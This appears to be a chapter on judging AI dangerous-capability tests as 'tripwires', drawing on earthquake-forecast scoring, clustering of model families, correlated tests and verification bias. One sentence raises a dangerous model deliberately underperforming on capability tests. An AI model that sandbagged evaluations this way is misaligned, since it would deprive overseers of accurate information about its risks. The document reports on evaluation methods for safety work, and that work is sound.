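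The problem gets worse when researchers tune more than the threshold. In *A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) looked for warning signs of earthquakes in the natural voltages of the ground in Taiwan. Their alarm had eight adjustable settings, including how unusual a signal must be and how long the alarm lasts. They tried hundreds of thousands of combinations and scored each one by its gap below the diagonal. With only 105 earthquakes in the data, some combinations were bound to score well by chance, so they chose the settings on one part of the data and checked them on another. They regard a forecasting method as practical only if its performance is comparable and significant on both parts. They note that earlier studies of this kind had stopped after choosing the settings.

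A developer with five events has too few to choose a threshold on some and test it on the rest. It can instead set the threshold before the results exist, as a tripwire requires anyway, and test only that threshold. If it later finds that a different threshold would have caught more events, that threshold is a candidate to test on the next set of models.

Another option is to test the whole ranking, which requires no choice of threshold. Only 150 of the 15,504 orderings have an area skill score at least as high as the invented tripwire's, so the probability of doing this well by chance is 0.010. This is stronger evidence than any single threshold provides, but it supports the score's ranking of models, not the placement of the threshold. Testing several capabilities brings the same danger of hindsight. If ten useless tripwires each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 40%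 chance that at least one passes.

### What a tripwire has to beat

Random alarms are a weak baseline because they ignore what is already known about where earthquakes occur. Suppose a country has two regions of equal size, and one of them has 80% of the earthquakes (invented figures). A permanent alarm over that region catches 80% of earthquakes while covering half the country. The result lies 30 percentage points below the diagonal, although the forecaster has only repeated where earthquakes usually occur, without predicting when one will.

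Seismologists deal with this by weighting each place by the number of earthquakes that a reference model expects there, so an alarm over a dangerous region adds more to the alarm rate. The permanent alarm above then has an alarm rate of 0.80 and a miss rate of 0.20, which puts it on the diagonal. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes both the unweighted alarm rate and one weighted by the rate of past earthquakes in each cell.

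For AI models, the obvious baseline, corresponding to past earthquakes in earthquake prediction, is the release date. Capabilities have been rising, so sorting models from newest to oldest may put most of the dangerous ones near the top. A general capability index, which combines a model's results on many ordinary tests into one number, may rank them even better. If a developer's expensive test for biological weapons ranks models no better than their release dates do, the developer has learned little from running it.

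To weight the alarm rate, let the reference model give each unit *i* a probability *pᵢ* of being an event. The unit's weight is its share of the total:

*wᵢ* = *pᵢ* / (*p*₁ + … + *p_N*)

The weighted alarm rate is the sum of the weights of the flagged units. Suppose the ten newer models in the invented data each have a 40% chance of being dangerous according to their dates, and the ten older ones each have a 10% chance. The reference model expects five events in all, so each newer model has a weight of 0.08 and each older one 0.02. If all seven flagged models are new, the weighted alarm rate is 7 × 0.08 = 0.56 instead of 0.35. Alarms that used only the dates would now be expected to catch 2.8 of the five events, and the probability that they catch at least four is

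5 × 0.56⁴ × 0.44 + 0.56⁵ = 0.27

The tripwire has the same misses and the same seven alarms as before. It looked promising compared with random alarms, but this test gives little reason to think it adds any information beyond the calendar.

The answer depends heavily on the weights:

| Weight of each newer model (invented data) | Weight of each older model | Weighted alarm rate | Chance probability |
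|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.054 |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Comparing only models of similar age avoids the need for the weights. Suppose four of the five events are among the ten newer models, and the missed event is an older model. The tripwire flagged seven of the newer models, including all four events. Seven flags placed at random among those ten would catch all four events 17% of the time. This is slightly more favourable to the tripwire than 27%, because it counts each model as an event at most once, but it is still weak evidence.

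The tripwire's alarms could still be correct even if they predicted events no better than release dates did. In this last example, a developer that skipped the test and flagged all ten newer models would also catch four of the five events. The test catches as many with seven alarms, so the developer would have to decide whether avoiding three sets of precautions justifies the cost of testing. A test could also be useful for exceptions, such as an older model that has gained a dangerous ability from better tools, although the invented tripwire missed a model of that kind.

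### Where the weights come from

A reference model should use only information available before the test results. If the developer estimated the 40% and 10% from the same five events it uses for scoring, the reference would benefit from hindsight and be unfairly hard to beat. But a developer with five events has few other events from which to estimate those percentages.

Seismologists also have few large earthquakes to work with, so they count smaller ones. The alarm rate of 0.325 for M8 is weighted, and Molchan and Romashkova estimated the weights from about 8,500 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 and above, assuming that the usual ratio of large to small earthquakes holds in each region. The higher figure of 0.354 is an upper limit that allows for error in this estimate. A developer could try something similar by recording how quickly models acquired easier skills in the same field and assuming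 that harder ones follow the same pattern. However, a long record supports the earthquake ratio, and nobody has an equally good reason to expect the step from answering biology questions to guiding laboratory work to follow a fixed pattern.

The choice of reference can decide the result, as it did in California. For the ten-year experiment there, John Rundle and others used pattern informatics, which looks for changes in the pattern of small earthquakes. Zechar and Jordan compared it with the national seismic hazard map, which combines past earthquakes with zones of background activity and detailed information about faults. They also compared it with relative intensity, which is just a smoothed map of past earthquakes. With relative intensity as the reference, neither pattern informatics nor the hazard map showed a significant gain.

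With the hazard map as the reference, the same data and program gave the significant gains that *Earthquake forecasts for the CSEP Japan experiment based on the RI algorithm* reports, over half of the diagram, for both pattern informatics and relative intensity. The smoothed map contains no theory of how earthquakes develop, yet it also beat the hazard map, so this comparison alone doesn't show that pattern informatics detects anything about that process. A claim that a tripwire has skill therefore means little until the developer names the reference, which should be the best simple predictor available.

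Mohammadigheymasi and colleagues directly tested whether the stress indicator in their Zagros forecast added anything to the background rate by shuffling the indicator's values around the map many times. They chose the best thresholds afresh for each shuffled map, because they had also chosen the real map's thresholds with hindsight. The improvement had a chance probability of 0.012 when they shuffled every cell separately, and 0.057 when the shuffles kept the indicator's spatial pattern intact. They regard the second version as more conservative and conclude that the indicator's contribution is suggestive but not established.

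A developer could do the same with its test scores, shuffling them only among models released at about the same time. It would face the same choice of how to shuffle, because models from one laboratory tend to have similar scores, as neighbouring cells on a map do.

### What weighting does to the curve

Molchan proved that a weighted curve is an upside-down ROC curve only if the weights match the true rates of events, because every strategy that uses no information beyond the known rates then lands on the diagonal. Random alarms in a place catch events in proportion to the rate of events there, but they add to the alarm rate in proportion to that place's weight. If the two proportions differ anywhere, some of these strategies land below the diagonal and appear to have skill.

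When the weights match, the horizontal axis is the probability that an event drawn from the reference model alone would fall under an alarm. This is the false-alarm rate in a test of whether events simply follow the reference model or the forecaster has additional information about where they fall. The horizontal axis of the earlier ROC curve was instead the false-positive rate among harmless models.

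The weights have to suit the purpose. Weighting each model by its number of users, by analogy with Molchan's population weights, makes the alarm axis reflect disruption, but the diagonal is then no longer a fair baseline for skill. A developer that wants to measure both disruption and skill needs two diagrams.

Weights that are good for testing skill can also be a poor guide to where to raise alarms. Molchan shows that the best strategy on a weighted diagram flags a unit when its probability of being an event is high *relative to its weight*. Suppose a new model's date alone implied a 40% chance of being dangerous and its test results suggest 50%, while an old model's date implied 10% and its results suggest 20%. The old model would be flagged first, because its risk is twice what its date implied and the new model's is only 1.25 times. That is sensible if the aim is to show that the test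 adds information. But a developer deciding on safeguards should flag the new model first, because it is more likely to be dangerous and the precautions cost the same.

### Scoring alarms as bets

Gambling scores extend the idea of rewarding surprising successes by giving each alarm its own odds. Zechar and Zhuang (2010) explain Zhuang's version in *Risk and return*. The forecaster stakes one credit of reputation on each alarm. If the reference model gives the alarm a probability *p* of success, a correct alarm wins (1 − *p*)/*p* credits and a wrong one loses the stake. The average gain is zero if the reference model is right, so a forecaster who only repeats the reference model should break even over time.

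In the invented data, a correct alarm on a newer model, with *p* = 0.40, wins 1.5 credits. The tripwire's four correct alarms win 6 credits and its three false ones lose 3, for a net gain of 3. If the alarms carried no information beyond the dates, seven such bets would still gain at least 3 credits 29% of the time, which is close to the result from the weighted alarm rate. If one of the four correct alarms had been on an older model, with *p* = 0.10, it would have won 9 credits and raised the total gain to 10.5.

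Zechar and Zhuang used the score to judge Reverse Tracing of Precursors, a method that became known in 2003 when its developers claimed to have predicted two large earthquakes. By the time of the study, the method had produced 29 alarms, including the two behind those claims. They covered several parts of the world, and most lasted about nine months. Several were hard to score. One of the two behind the 2003 claims came in a memo that did not state a time window or define the target earthquake. Another alarm seemed to match an earthquake off Japan, but because the data were delayed, the developers declared it only after the earthquake. The method showed significant skill when Zechar and Zhuang included the disputed alarms, but did slightly worse than break even when they left them out.

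A capability tripwire is open to the same dispute if its developer hasn't written down, before the test, which capability counts, which version of the model it will test and what score triggers the alarm.

The odds can be unreliable. For an alarm in the North Pacific, the catalogue contained no earthquakes in the area of the target size or up to one magnitude smaller, so Zechar and Zhuang had to assume a rate. They chose half an earthquake over the catalogue's whole duration. This gave the alarm a 0.98% chance of success, so a hit would have won about 101 credits, more than all the other bets could lose together. Developers would have the same difficulty with a capability that no model has yet shown. Any value of *p* would be partly a guess, and a small change in it would greatly change the payoff.

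Gambling scores also treat the absence of an alarm differently. The developers of Reverse Tracing of Precursors only ever predicted that an earthquake *would* happen, so Zechar and Zhuang counted the absence of an alarm as no prediction, and the method lost no credit for earthquakes outside its alarms. That would be a serious flaw in scoring a tripwire, because when a model raises no alarm, an AI developer releases it with ordinary precautions, in effect betting that it is harmless. One can score those bets too, but with equal stakes a missed dangerous model loses one credit, the same as a false alarm.

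Molchan and Romashkova object that the score gives too much emphasis to guessing rare events. They describe a family of alternative weightings, with no obvious reason to prefer one. They also found that the significance of a result depends strongly on the choice of weights, the accuracy of the reference rates and how one divides the alarms into separate bets. For AI models, dividing the alarms would mean deciding whether six flagged versions of one model are one bet or six. A researcher can use any of these choices to push the result in either direction. M8 does better than chance on all the scores they tried, but they consider conclusions from the miss rate and alarm rate more reliable. They think it is premature to analyse any method statistically after as few earthquakes and as short a period of monitoring as Reverse Tracing of Precursors has had.

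## How does clustering distort the curve?

The chance probabilities calculated so far treat the five dangerous models in the invented data as independent pieces of evidence. Earthquakes are seldom independent, because a large one nearly always has aftershocks. AI models aren't independent either, because developers build many of them from earlier ones. This clustering can make a worthless alarm look statistically significant.

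### An earthquake rule that passed its test too easily

In *Testing earthquake predictions*, Luen and Stark (2008) used a deliberately naive rule to demonstrate the problem. Whenever an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more strikes anywhere in the world, the rule predicts another one within 21 days and 50 km. They applied it to the 2,013 earthquakes of that size in a global catalogue for 2000–2004. Each earthquake set off an alarm, and 320 of them fell within an alarm set off by an earlier one.

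Many of the 320 were aftershocks of larger earthquakes, so Luen and Stark scored a stricter version that counts an earthquake as caught only if no larger one had struck within 50 km in the previous 21 days. It caught 85, with alarms covering at most 0.036% of space and time.

To check whether catching 85 earthquakes could be luck, they used a common test, which keeps the alarms and each earthquake's place and size fixed but shuffles the times. The alarms never caught more than 48 earthquakes in 1,000 shuffled catalogues, so they estimated the probability of catching 85 or more by chance at below 0.001. The result was similar for the 996 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more. The rule caught 29 of these, compared with at most 19 in any shuffled catalogue.

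The test was misleading for two reasons. First, shuffling scatters each cluster over five years, so in the shuffled catalogues an earthquake no longer makes another one nearby more likely in the following weeks. The real catalogue scored better than the shuffled ones because earthquakes cluster, which seismologists already knew. Second, the test used the same alarms for every catalogue, although the rule would have issued different alarms if the earthquakes had come at different times. Rerunning the rule on each shuffled catalogue would fix the second problem but not the first, because those catalogues would still have no clusters.

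On a Molchan diagram, the stricter rule is at τ = 0.00036 and ν = 0.96, almost in the upper left corner. A rule that predicts an earthquake only after another has occurred can't predict the first in a cluster, and 1,693 of the 2,013 earthquakes had no other of that size nearby in the previous 21 days. Leaving out the 235 that followed a larger earthquake lowers the miss rate only to 95%. Yet the probability gain is well over 100, because the alarms cover so little of the globe. Alarms spread evenly over the same share of space and time would have predicted less than one earthquake on average.

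Luen and Stark found the same weakness in published claims. In 1999, the team behind M8 and a companion algorithm claimed to have predicted four of the five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997, and put the probability of doing so by chance below 1%. The calculation ignored clustering in time and held the alarms fixed. The 1% figure is therefore weak evidence that M8 worked, though the flaw doesn't show that its success was luck.

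Luen and Stark prefer to keep the real catalogue and test whether a method beats a simple automatic rule on the same earthquakes. They compare this to weather forecasting, where "if it rains today, predict rain tomorrow" works fairly well and a meteorologist who can't beat it has little to offer. This avoids having to model earthquakes as random, which is hard for large ones because there are too few to tell a good model from a bad one. Yan Kagan had already used an automatic rule to assess disputed predictions in Greece. Stark later added a coin toss, so that the rule raised an alarm after only some earthquakes.

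Comparing a prediction method with an automatic rule also has drawbacks. It doesn't show how likely a narrow win is to be luck, and a researcher who picks a weak rule will beat it easily. But the comparison is always possible, even where no validated clustering model exists. *The contribution of pattern recognition of seismic and morphostructural data* (2014) reports that two prediction algorithms for Italy clearly beat a model in which earthquakes strike independently, but that nobody had compared them with a clustering model because no rigorously validated one existed for Italy.

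### Declustering and its dangers

The usual alternative is to remove the clusters before testing, a step seismologists call declustering. The most common method deletes every earthquake in the catalogue that follows a larger one within a set time and distance. Researchers then treat the remaining earthquakes as independent.

Luen and Stark give several reasons for caution about declustering. Nobody can tell whether an earthquake is a main shock or a foreshock until later, if at all. Analysts choose the time and distance that define a cluster, and verdicts on prediction methods are known to be sensitive to those choices. Declustering also removes too many earthquakes. Independent earthquakes sometimes fall close together by chance, but a declustered catalogue has a minimum distance between them, so it is *less* clustered than a random one.

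Declustering helps to establish whether a method has skill, but the aftershocks it deletes may also have destroyed buildings. A miss rate from a declustered catalogue therefore leaves out earthquakes that people would have wanted to be warned about.

### Families of models

The obvious clusters in AI are families of models, meaning the sizes, checkpoints and fine-tuned versions that a developer makes from one base model. *PhyloLM* (2024) used the "genetic distance" between language models to predict their benchmark scores, and the predictions explained about 48% of the variation on average.

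Related models also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. Sharing a developer raised the agreement by about seven percentage points, as did sharing a base architecture. On a separate leaderboard, two closely related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

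Cybersecurity tests show a similar pattern. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into AISI's simulated corporate network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If both Astra models are dangerous and a tripwire flags them, the result is closer to one independent success than two.

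Suppose the events at ranks 1, 2 and 4 in the invented data are versions of one base model, and every other model is its own family. There are 18 families, and three of them are dangerous. Flagging the top seven models flags five families, including two of the three dangerous ones.

| Top seven models flagged (invented data) | Counted by release | Counted by family |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 20 | 18 |
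| Events | 5 | 3 |
| Alarm rate τ | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Miss rate ν | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Chance probability at this threshold | 0.031 | 0.17 |
| 95% interval for the miss rate | 0.5% to 72% | 0.8% to 91% |
| Area skill score | 0.765 | 0.73 |
| Chance probability of the area | 0.010 | 0.082 |

Of the 816 ways to choose three families from 18, 140 include at least two of the five flagged ones, so the new chance probability is about 0.17. That is more than five times the earlier probability, but the gap between the point on the diagram and the diagonal only falls from 0.45 to 0.39. Someone looking only at the curve would hardly notice the effect of clustering.

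Counting by family requires a rule for families with versions on both sides of the threshold. When only the top three models are flagged, they include two of the three versions of the dangerous base model. If one flagged version is enough, the miss rate by family is 0.67. If every version must be flagged, it is 1.00. Requiring only one flagged version also makes larger families more likely to be flagged. If each version of a harmless model has an independent 20% chance of a false alarm, a family of three has a 49% chance of at least one.

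It is better to score only the first version that the developer tested. Before testing the next one, the developer may already know that the base model is dangerous. It can then use the AI equivalent of Luen and Stark's automatic rule and flag every further version of a model already found to be an event. Suppose a reference study had confirmed the first of the three versions before the developer tested the other two. The automatic rule would flag those two, giving an alarm rate of 0.10 and a miss rate of 0.60. The tripwire gets the same rates by flagging its two highest-scoring models, but the automatic rule needs no further testing. Because that rule can never catch the first dangerous version of a new base model, a tripwire should be judged on whether it can.

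### Where a family begins and ends

Two versions of the same model can differ in dangerous capability. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it, including the previous version of Mythos, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. A tripwire on that simulation would have flagged only the newer checkpoint. On another simulation, "The Last Ones", success rose from three attempts in ten to six, though a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

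Models from rival developers can also be more alike than their origins suggest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete "The Last Ones", after Mythos. AISI reported on Mythos after making its February estimate of cyber progress, and Willison (2026), an AI blogger, noted AISI's GPT-5.5 result on 30 April 2026, so the two reports came at most about three months apart. According to The Decoder, AISI sees such abilities as increasingly a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. If so, rivals that improve at a similar pace will tend to cross a threshold at about the same time, even if neither copied the other.

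On WMDP-Chem, a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports scores of 78.2% for GLM-5.3, 77.5% for GLM-5.2 from the same family, and 77% for Kimi K3, a competing model. Nearly any threshold would flag all three or none. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differ. They also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. An outsider who groups models by developer could therefore miss some of the dependence between them.

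The probabilities are sensitive to how events are grouped. If the event at rank 7 also belonged with the first family, because the same technical advance lay behind both, only two of the 17 remaining clusters would be dangerous. The tripwire would catch one of the two, and random alarms would do at least as well 43% of the time.

### When to count families and when to count releases

The family is the better unit for estimating how the tripwire will perform on the next base model, so the significance test and the interval for the miss rate should use families.

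To estimate how much harm the misses could do or how much work the alarms create, a developer should count each release separately. Willison points out that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws but, unlike Mythos, was generally available. A developer that misses a base model and releases six versions of it has left six products without safeguards, even though its test failed only once. It should publish both curves, one counting releases and one counting base models.

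The choice of how to count related models can decide a result, so researchers should make it before they see the data. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested how much of the agreement between AI benchmarks comes from newer models being better at everything. Zhu predicted beforehand that adjusting for release date would lower the share of common variation explained by the main factor by at least 15 percentage points. The drop was 14.9 points when each setting of a model was counted separately and 24.1 when each base model was counted once. Zhu had chosen the first method in advance and reported the prediction as failed.

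One compromise between the two is to weight each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) does in its reanalysis of METR's test data. With the same weights, the three related events in the invented data count as 1.7 models instead of one or three. Flagging the top seven then gives an alarm rate of 0.31 and a miss rate of 0.27, between the two earlier points.

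Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a hierarchical model that gives each language one component shared by its whole family and another specific to that language. Applied to AI models, this method would estimate how much of a test's success depends on the base model and how much on the version. But three dangerous families, two of them with a single member, are far too few to separate the components.

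### Related questions within one test

Clustering also affects the score of a single model, because questions often come in related groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the remedy. A score's standard error measures how much it would vary if the test had drawn different questions. The ordinary formula assumes that every question is independent. The clustered version adds a term for questions in the same group that tend to be right or wrong together:

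SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

Here *n* is the number of questions, *sᵢ* is the score on question *i*, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If scores within a group are unrelated, the extra term is about zero. If they always agree, each group counts as one question.

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three tests. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, 1.88 times on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into many languages, and only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, the DROP score was only as reliable as one from about a ninth as many independent questions.

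Larger errors in the score cause more misses and more false alarms for models near the threshold. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a threshold of 60%, and a dangerous model would get 70% of all such questions right (invented figures). If the questions are independent, the standard error is 4.6 points and the tripwire misses the model about 1.5% of the time. If they come in 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the standard error is 7.9 points and the tripwire misses it about 10% of the time. For a harmless model that would get 50% right, the same clustering raises the chance of a false alarm from about 2% to 12%.

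Some of this error is common to every model that takes the test. If a test happens to contain an unusually hard group of questions, all the scores fall, and a fixed threshold could miss several dangerous models at once even if the ranking hardly changes.

Later work on AI capabilities has taken such groups into account. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* calculated intervals around its estimates by resampling whole families of tasks 1,000 times, using METR data with 228 tasks in 79 families. AISI resampled both tasks and repeated runs of each task when it estimated the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. It warned that its longest estimates relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and no resampling method can make up for so few tasks. However, Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

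### Tripwires that fail together

A developer might run a second test for the same capability and respond if either test raises an alarm. If each misses 20% of dangerous models and their misses are independent, both miss the same model only 4% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the joint miss rate is

ν² + ρν(1 − ν)

If two tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss the same dangerous model is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, three times what it would be if the tests were independent.

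The next table assumes a base rate of 25%, a false-positive rate of 20% for each test, and the same correlation between false alarms as between misses. The last column gives one miss the same weight as ten alarms.

| Tests used (invented data) | Joint miss rate | False-positive rate | Alarm rate | Loss per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 85 |
| Two, correlation 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 61 |
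| Two, correlation 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 73 |
| Two, correlation 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 85 |

Correlation also reduces false alarms, because both tests tend to flag the same harmless models. At a correlation of 0.5, the second test still helps, but only half as much as an independent one would.

Each added test lowers the joint miss rate by less than the one before. Three tests that each miss 20% of dangerous models would all miss the same model 0.8% of the time if their failures were independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, that rises to about 9% under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated failures. Ten such tests would still miss 3.4% of dangerous models, slightly less than the 4% that two independent tests would miss.

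Ordinary benchmark scores suggest that independence is a poor assumption. Across 96 model configurations scored on 12 benchmarks, Zhu found that every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks to a single factor.

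Other analyses find less agreement. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main component explains about half of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, although some of its correlations rest on as few as five models. Epoch AI also warns that a wide range of release dates inflates the figures, since a model from 2019 would do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test. Zhu describes an earlier study by Kearns in which adjusting for the expected effects of scale lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

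Less data has been published from dangerous-capability tests. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives four models' scores on hazardous biology and hazardous chemistry questions, and the models rank in the same order on both. That would happen by chance one time in 24, and some of the gaps between models are smaller than the margins of error.

A correlation between scores produces a weaker correlation between misses. If dangerous models' scores on two tests follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.73, and each test misses 20% of the models, the misses have a correlation of about 0.5 and both tests miss about 12% of the models. With a score correlation of 0.48, both miss about 8.5%. The true correlation for dangerous models could be lower, because they differ less in ability than models in general do, which usually weakens a correlation. It could also be higher, because weak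 elicitation or deliberate underperformance would lower a dangerous model's scores on every test.

A developer that tests 20 models for three capabilities has 60 units, but they are not independent, because a model that is dangerous in one field is more likely to be dangerous in another. If results for the same model have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 units provide about as much evidence as 30 independent ones.

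Two tests can also fail together because AI models grade the answers to both. Kim and colleagues found that an AI grader tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Using graders from different companies may help less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If all three models had equally large errors, averaging their forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

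A second tripwire is therefore most useful if it can detect dangerous capabilities that the first one misses. For example, if an AI model grades the first test, human experts could grade the second, so that a flaw in the AI grader would not affect both.

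## What happens when dangerous capabilities go unobserved?

If all of a developer's tests miss a model's dangerous capability, the developer may never learn that the model is dangerous. The miss is recorded only if someone later finds the capability through a reference study, an outsider's test or an incident. Until then, the model counts as harmless and the lack of an alarm counts as correct.

The invented data avoid this problem because the reference study examined all 20 models, including the 13 that raised no alarm when the threshold was at the seventh. A real developer has much less reason to study a model that scored below the threshold, so it is most likely to overlook the events its tripwire missed.

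### How the observed miss rate goes wrong

Let *d*₁ be the chance that someone finds an event that raised an alarm, and *d*₀ the chance that someone finds an event that did not. The tripwire catches a share 1 − ν of all events, and people later confirm a fraction *d*₁ of those. It misses a share ν, and people later discover a fraction *d*₀ of those. The miss rate calculated from the known events is therefore

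observed miss rate = ν*d*₀ / (ν*d*₀ + (1 − ν)*d*₁)

In every row below, the true miss rate is 20% and the true base rate is 25%.

| How events come to light (invented data) | *d*₁ | *d*₀ | Observed miss rate | Observed base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close study of flagged models, some study of the rest | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8% | 19.5% |
| Study of flagged models only | 0.9 | 0 | 0% | 18% |
| Equal study of all models | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 12.5% |
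| Harm after release | 0.2 | 0.9 | 53% | 8.5% |

In the last row, an event counts only if the model visibly causes harm. When safeguards prevent that harm after a correct alarm, the record leaves out that alarm but still includes misses.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The observed odds of a miss are the true odds, ν/(1 − ν), multiplied by *d*₀/*d*₁. In the first row the true odds are 1 to 4, and unflagged events are a third as likely to come to light, so the observed odds are 1 to 12. An outsider can also work backwards from a reported miss rate. A reported rate of 8% would mean a true rate of about 50% if flagged events were 12 times as likely to come to light as unflagged ones. A developer that publishes a miss rate should therefore say how hard it looked for events on each side of the threshold.

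When the two chances are equal they cancel, and the observed miss rate is right on average. But the developer still fails to observe half the events in the third row, so it would think only 29% of its alarms were correct, when the true figure is 57%. It would also put the chance that an unflagged model is dangerous at 4% instead of 8%.

The alarm rate can be calculated without a reference study, so undiscovered events move a point on the Molchan diagram only up or down. But they can distort the whole curve. If the developer studies only the seven flagged models, it knows of four events, at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7. The curve drawn from these events reaches a miss rate of zero at the threshold in use, as it would for any test, even a bad one. The area skill score rises from 0.765 to 0.85.

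Discovery also takes time. Suppose each missed model has a 20% chance of discovery in each year after its release, while *d*₁ stays at 0.9. A tripwire with a true miss rate of 20% would appear to miss 5% of events after one year, 12% after three and nearly 20% after ten. The newest models will therefore tend to have the lowest apparent miss rates, so a developer should report the miss rate separately for each year of release.

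### Earthquake catalogues and cancer tests

Earthquake catalogues are incomplete too, because instruments miss many small earthquakes. Seismologists estimate a magnitude of completeness, the smallest magnitude above which a catalogue contains every earthquake in a region. If it is 2.6 from 1980 onwards, a researcher can score a forecast on earthquakes above 2.6 since 1980 without worrying about gaps in the catalogue. Seismometers also work the same way whether or not a forecaster has declared an alarm, so any gaps should affect predicted and unpredicted earthquakes about equally.

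An AI developer could copy this rule by counting only capabilities so obvious that any reference study would find them, and only from the date its reference studies became good enough. The miss rate would then be more trustworthy, but it would leave out subtler capabilities, which a tripwire is probably more likely to miss.

Medicine is a closer comparison because the test result itself often determines who gets checked. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's PSA is above a set level, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they learn little about how many men below that level have cancer. This problem, called verification bias, is hard to avoid because reference tests can be too invasive or expensive to use on everyone, as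 *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* points out.

According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only the patients who test positive makes a test look better at finding disease than it is, and worse at clearing healthy people. The same happens with AI models. Suppose the developer studies all seven flagged models and four of the other 13, and those four turn out to be harmless. Among these 11 models, the tripwire missed no dangerous ones and falsely flagged three of the seven harmless ones. Its miss rate appears to be 0% and its false-positive rate 43%, when both are really 20%.

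A related bias arises when researchers use a weaker check for people who test negative. One study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung) used angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels, as its reference test. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography. For the other 74, the researchers relied on seeing no evidence of an embolism afterwards. An AI developer would do much the same if it had experts probe its flagged models for weeks but treated an unflagged model as harmless because nobody had reported an incident. The weaker check makes both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate look too low, because each undiscovered miss is counted as a harmless model that was correctly left unflagged.

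Medical researchers often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Another review found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

### Auditing the models that raised no alarm

The standard remedy is to check a random sample of the cases that tested negative and scale up the result. Begg and Greenes published a correction of this kind for medical tests in 1983. It assumes that among patients with the same test result, those who had the reference test are as likely to be ill as those who did not. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applies it to a breast cancer test with three results (positive, suspect and negative), using the verified patients in each group to estimate how many of the unverified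 ones have cancer.

Suppose the developer of the 20 invented models can audit only four of the 13 that raised no alarm. One of the 13 is dangerous, so the audit has a 4/13, or 31%, chance of including it. If it does, a quarter of the sample is dangerous, which implies 3.25 dangerous models among the 13. Adding the four dangerous models the tripwire caught gives an estimated miss rate of 3.25/7.25, or 0.45. If the audit doesn't include the dangerous model, the estimate is 0. Neither estimate matches the true rate of 0.20.

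An audit that finds nothing is weak reassurance. If five of the 13 models were dangerous, a random sample of four would contain none of them about 10% of the time. In that case, the tripwire would have missed five of nine events, or 56%. If only one model were dangerous, the developer would have to audit 12 of the 13 to have at least a 90% chance of finding it.

The difficulty comes from the small number of misses, not the share of models audited. If ten of 130 unflagged models were dangerous, an audit of 40 would find at least one of the ten 98% of the time. Medical statisticians have run into the same limit. In the full title of the PSA paper, they describe the corrections as inadequate "when there are few false negatives". A good tripwire has few misses by design, so its miss rate is especially hard to estimate from an audit.

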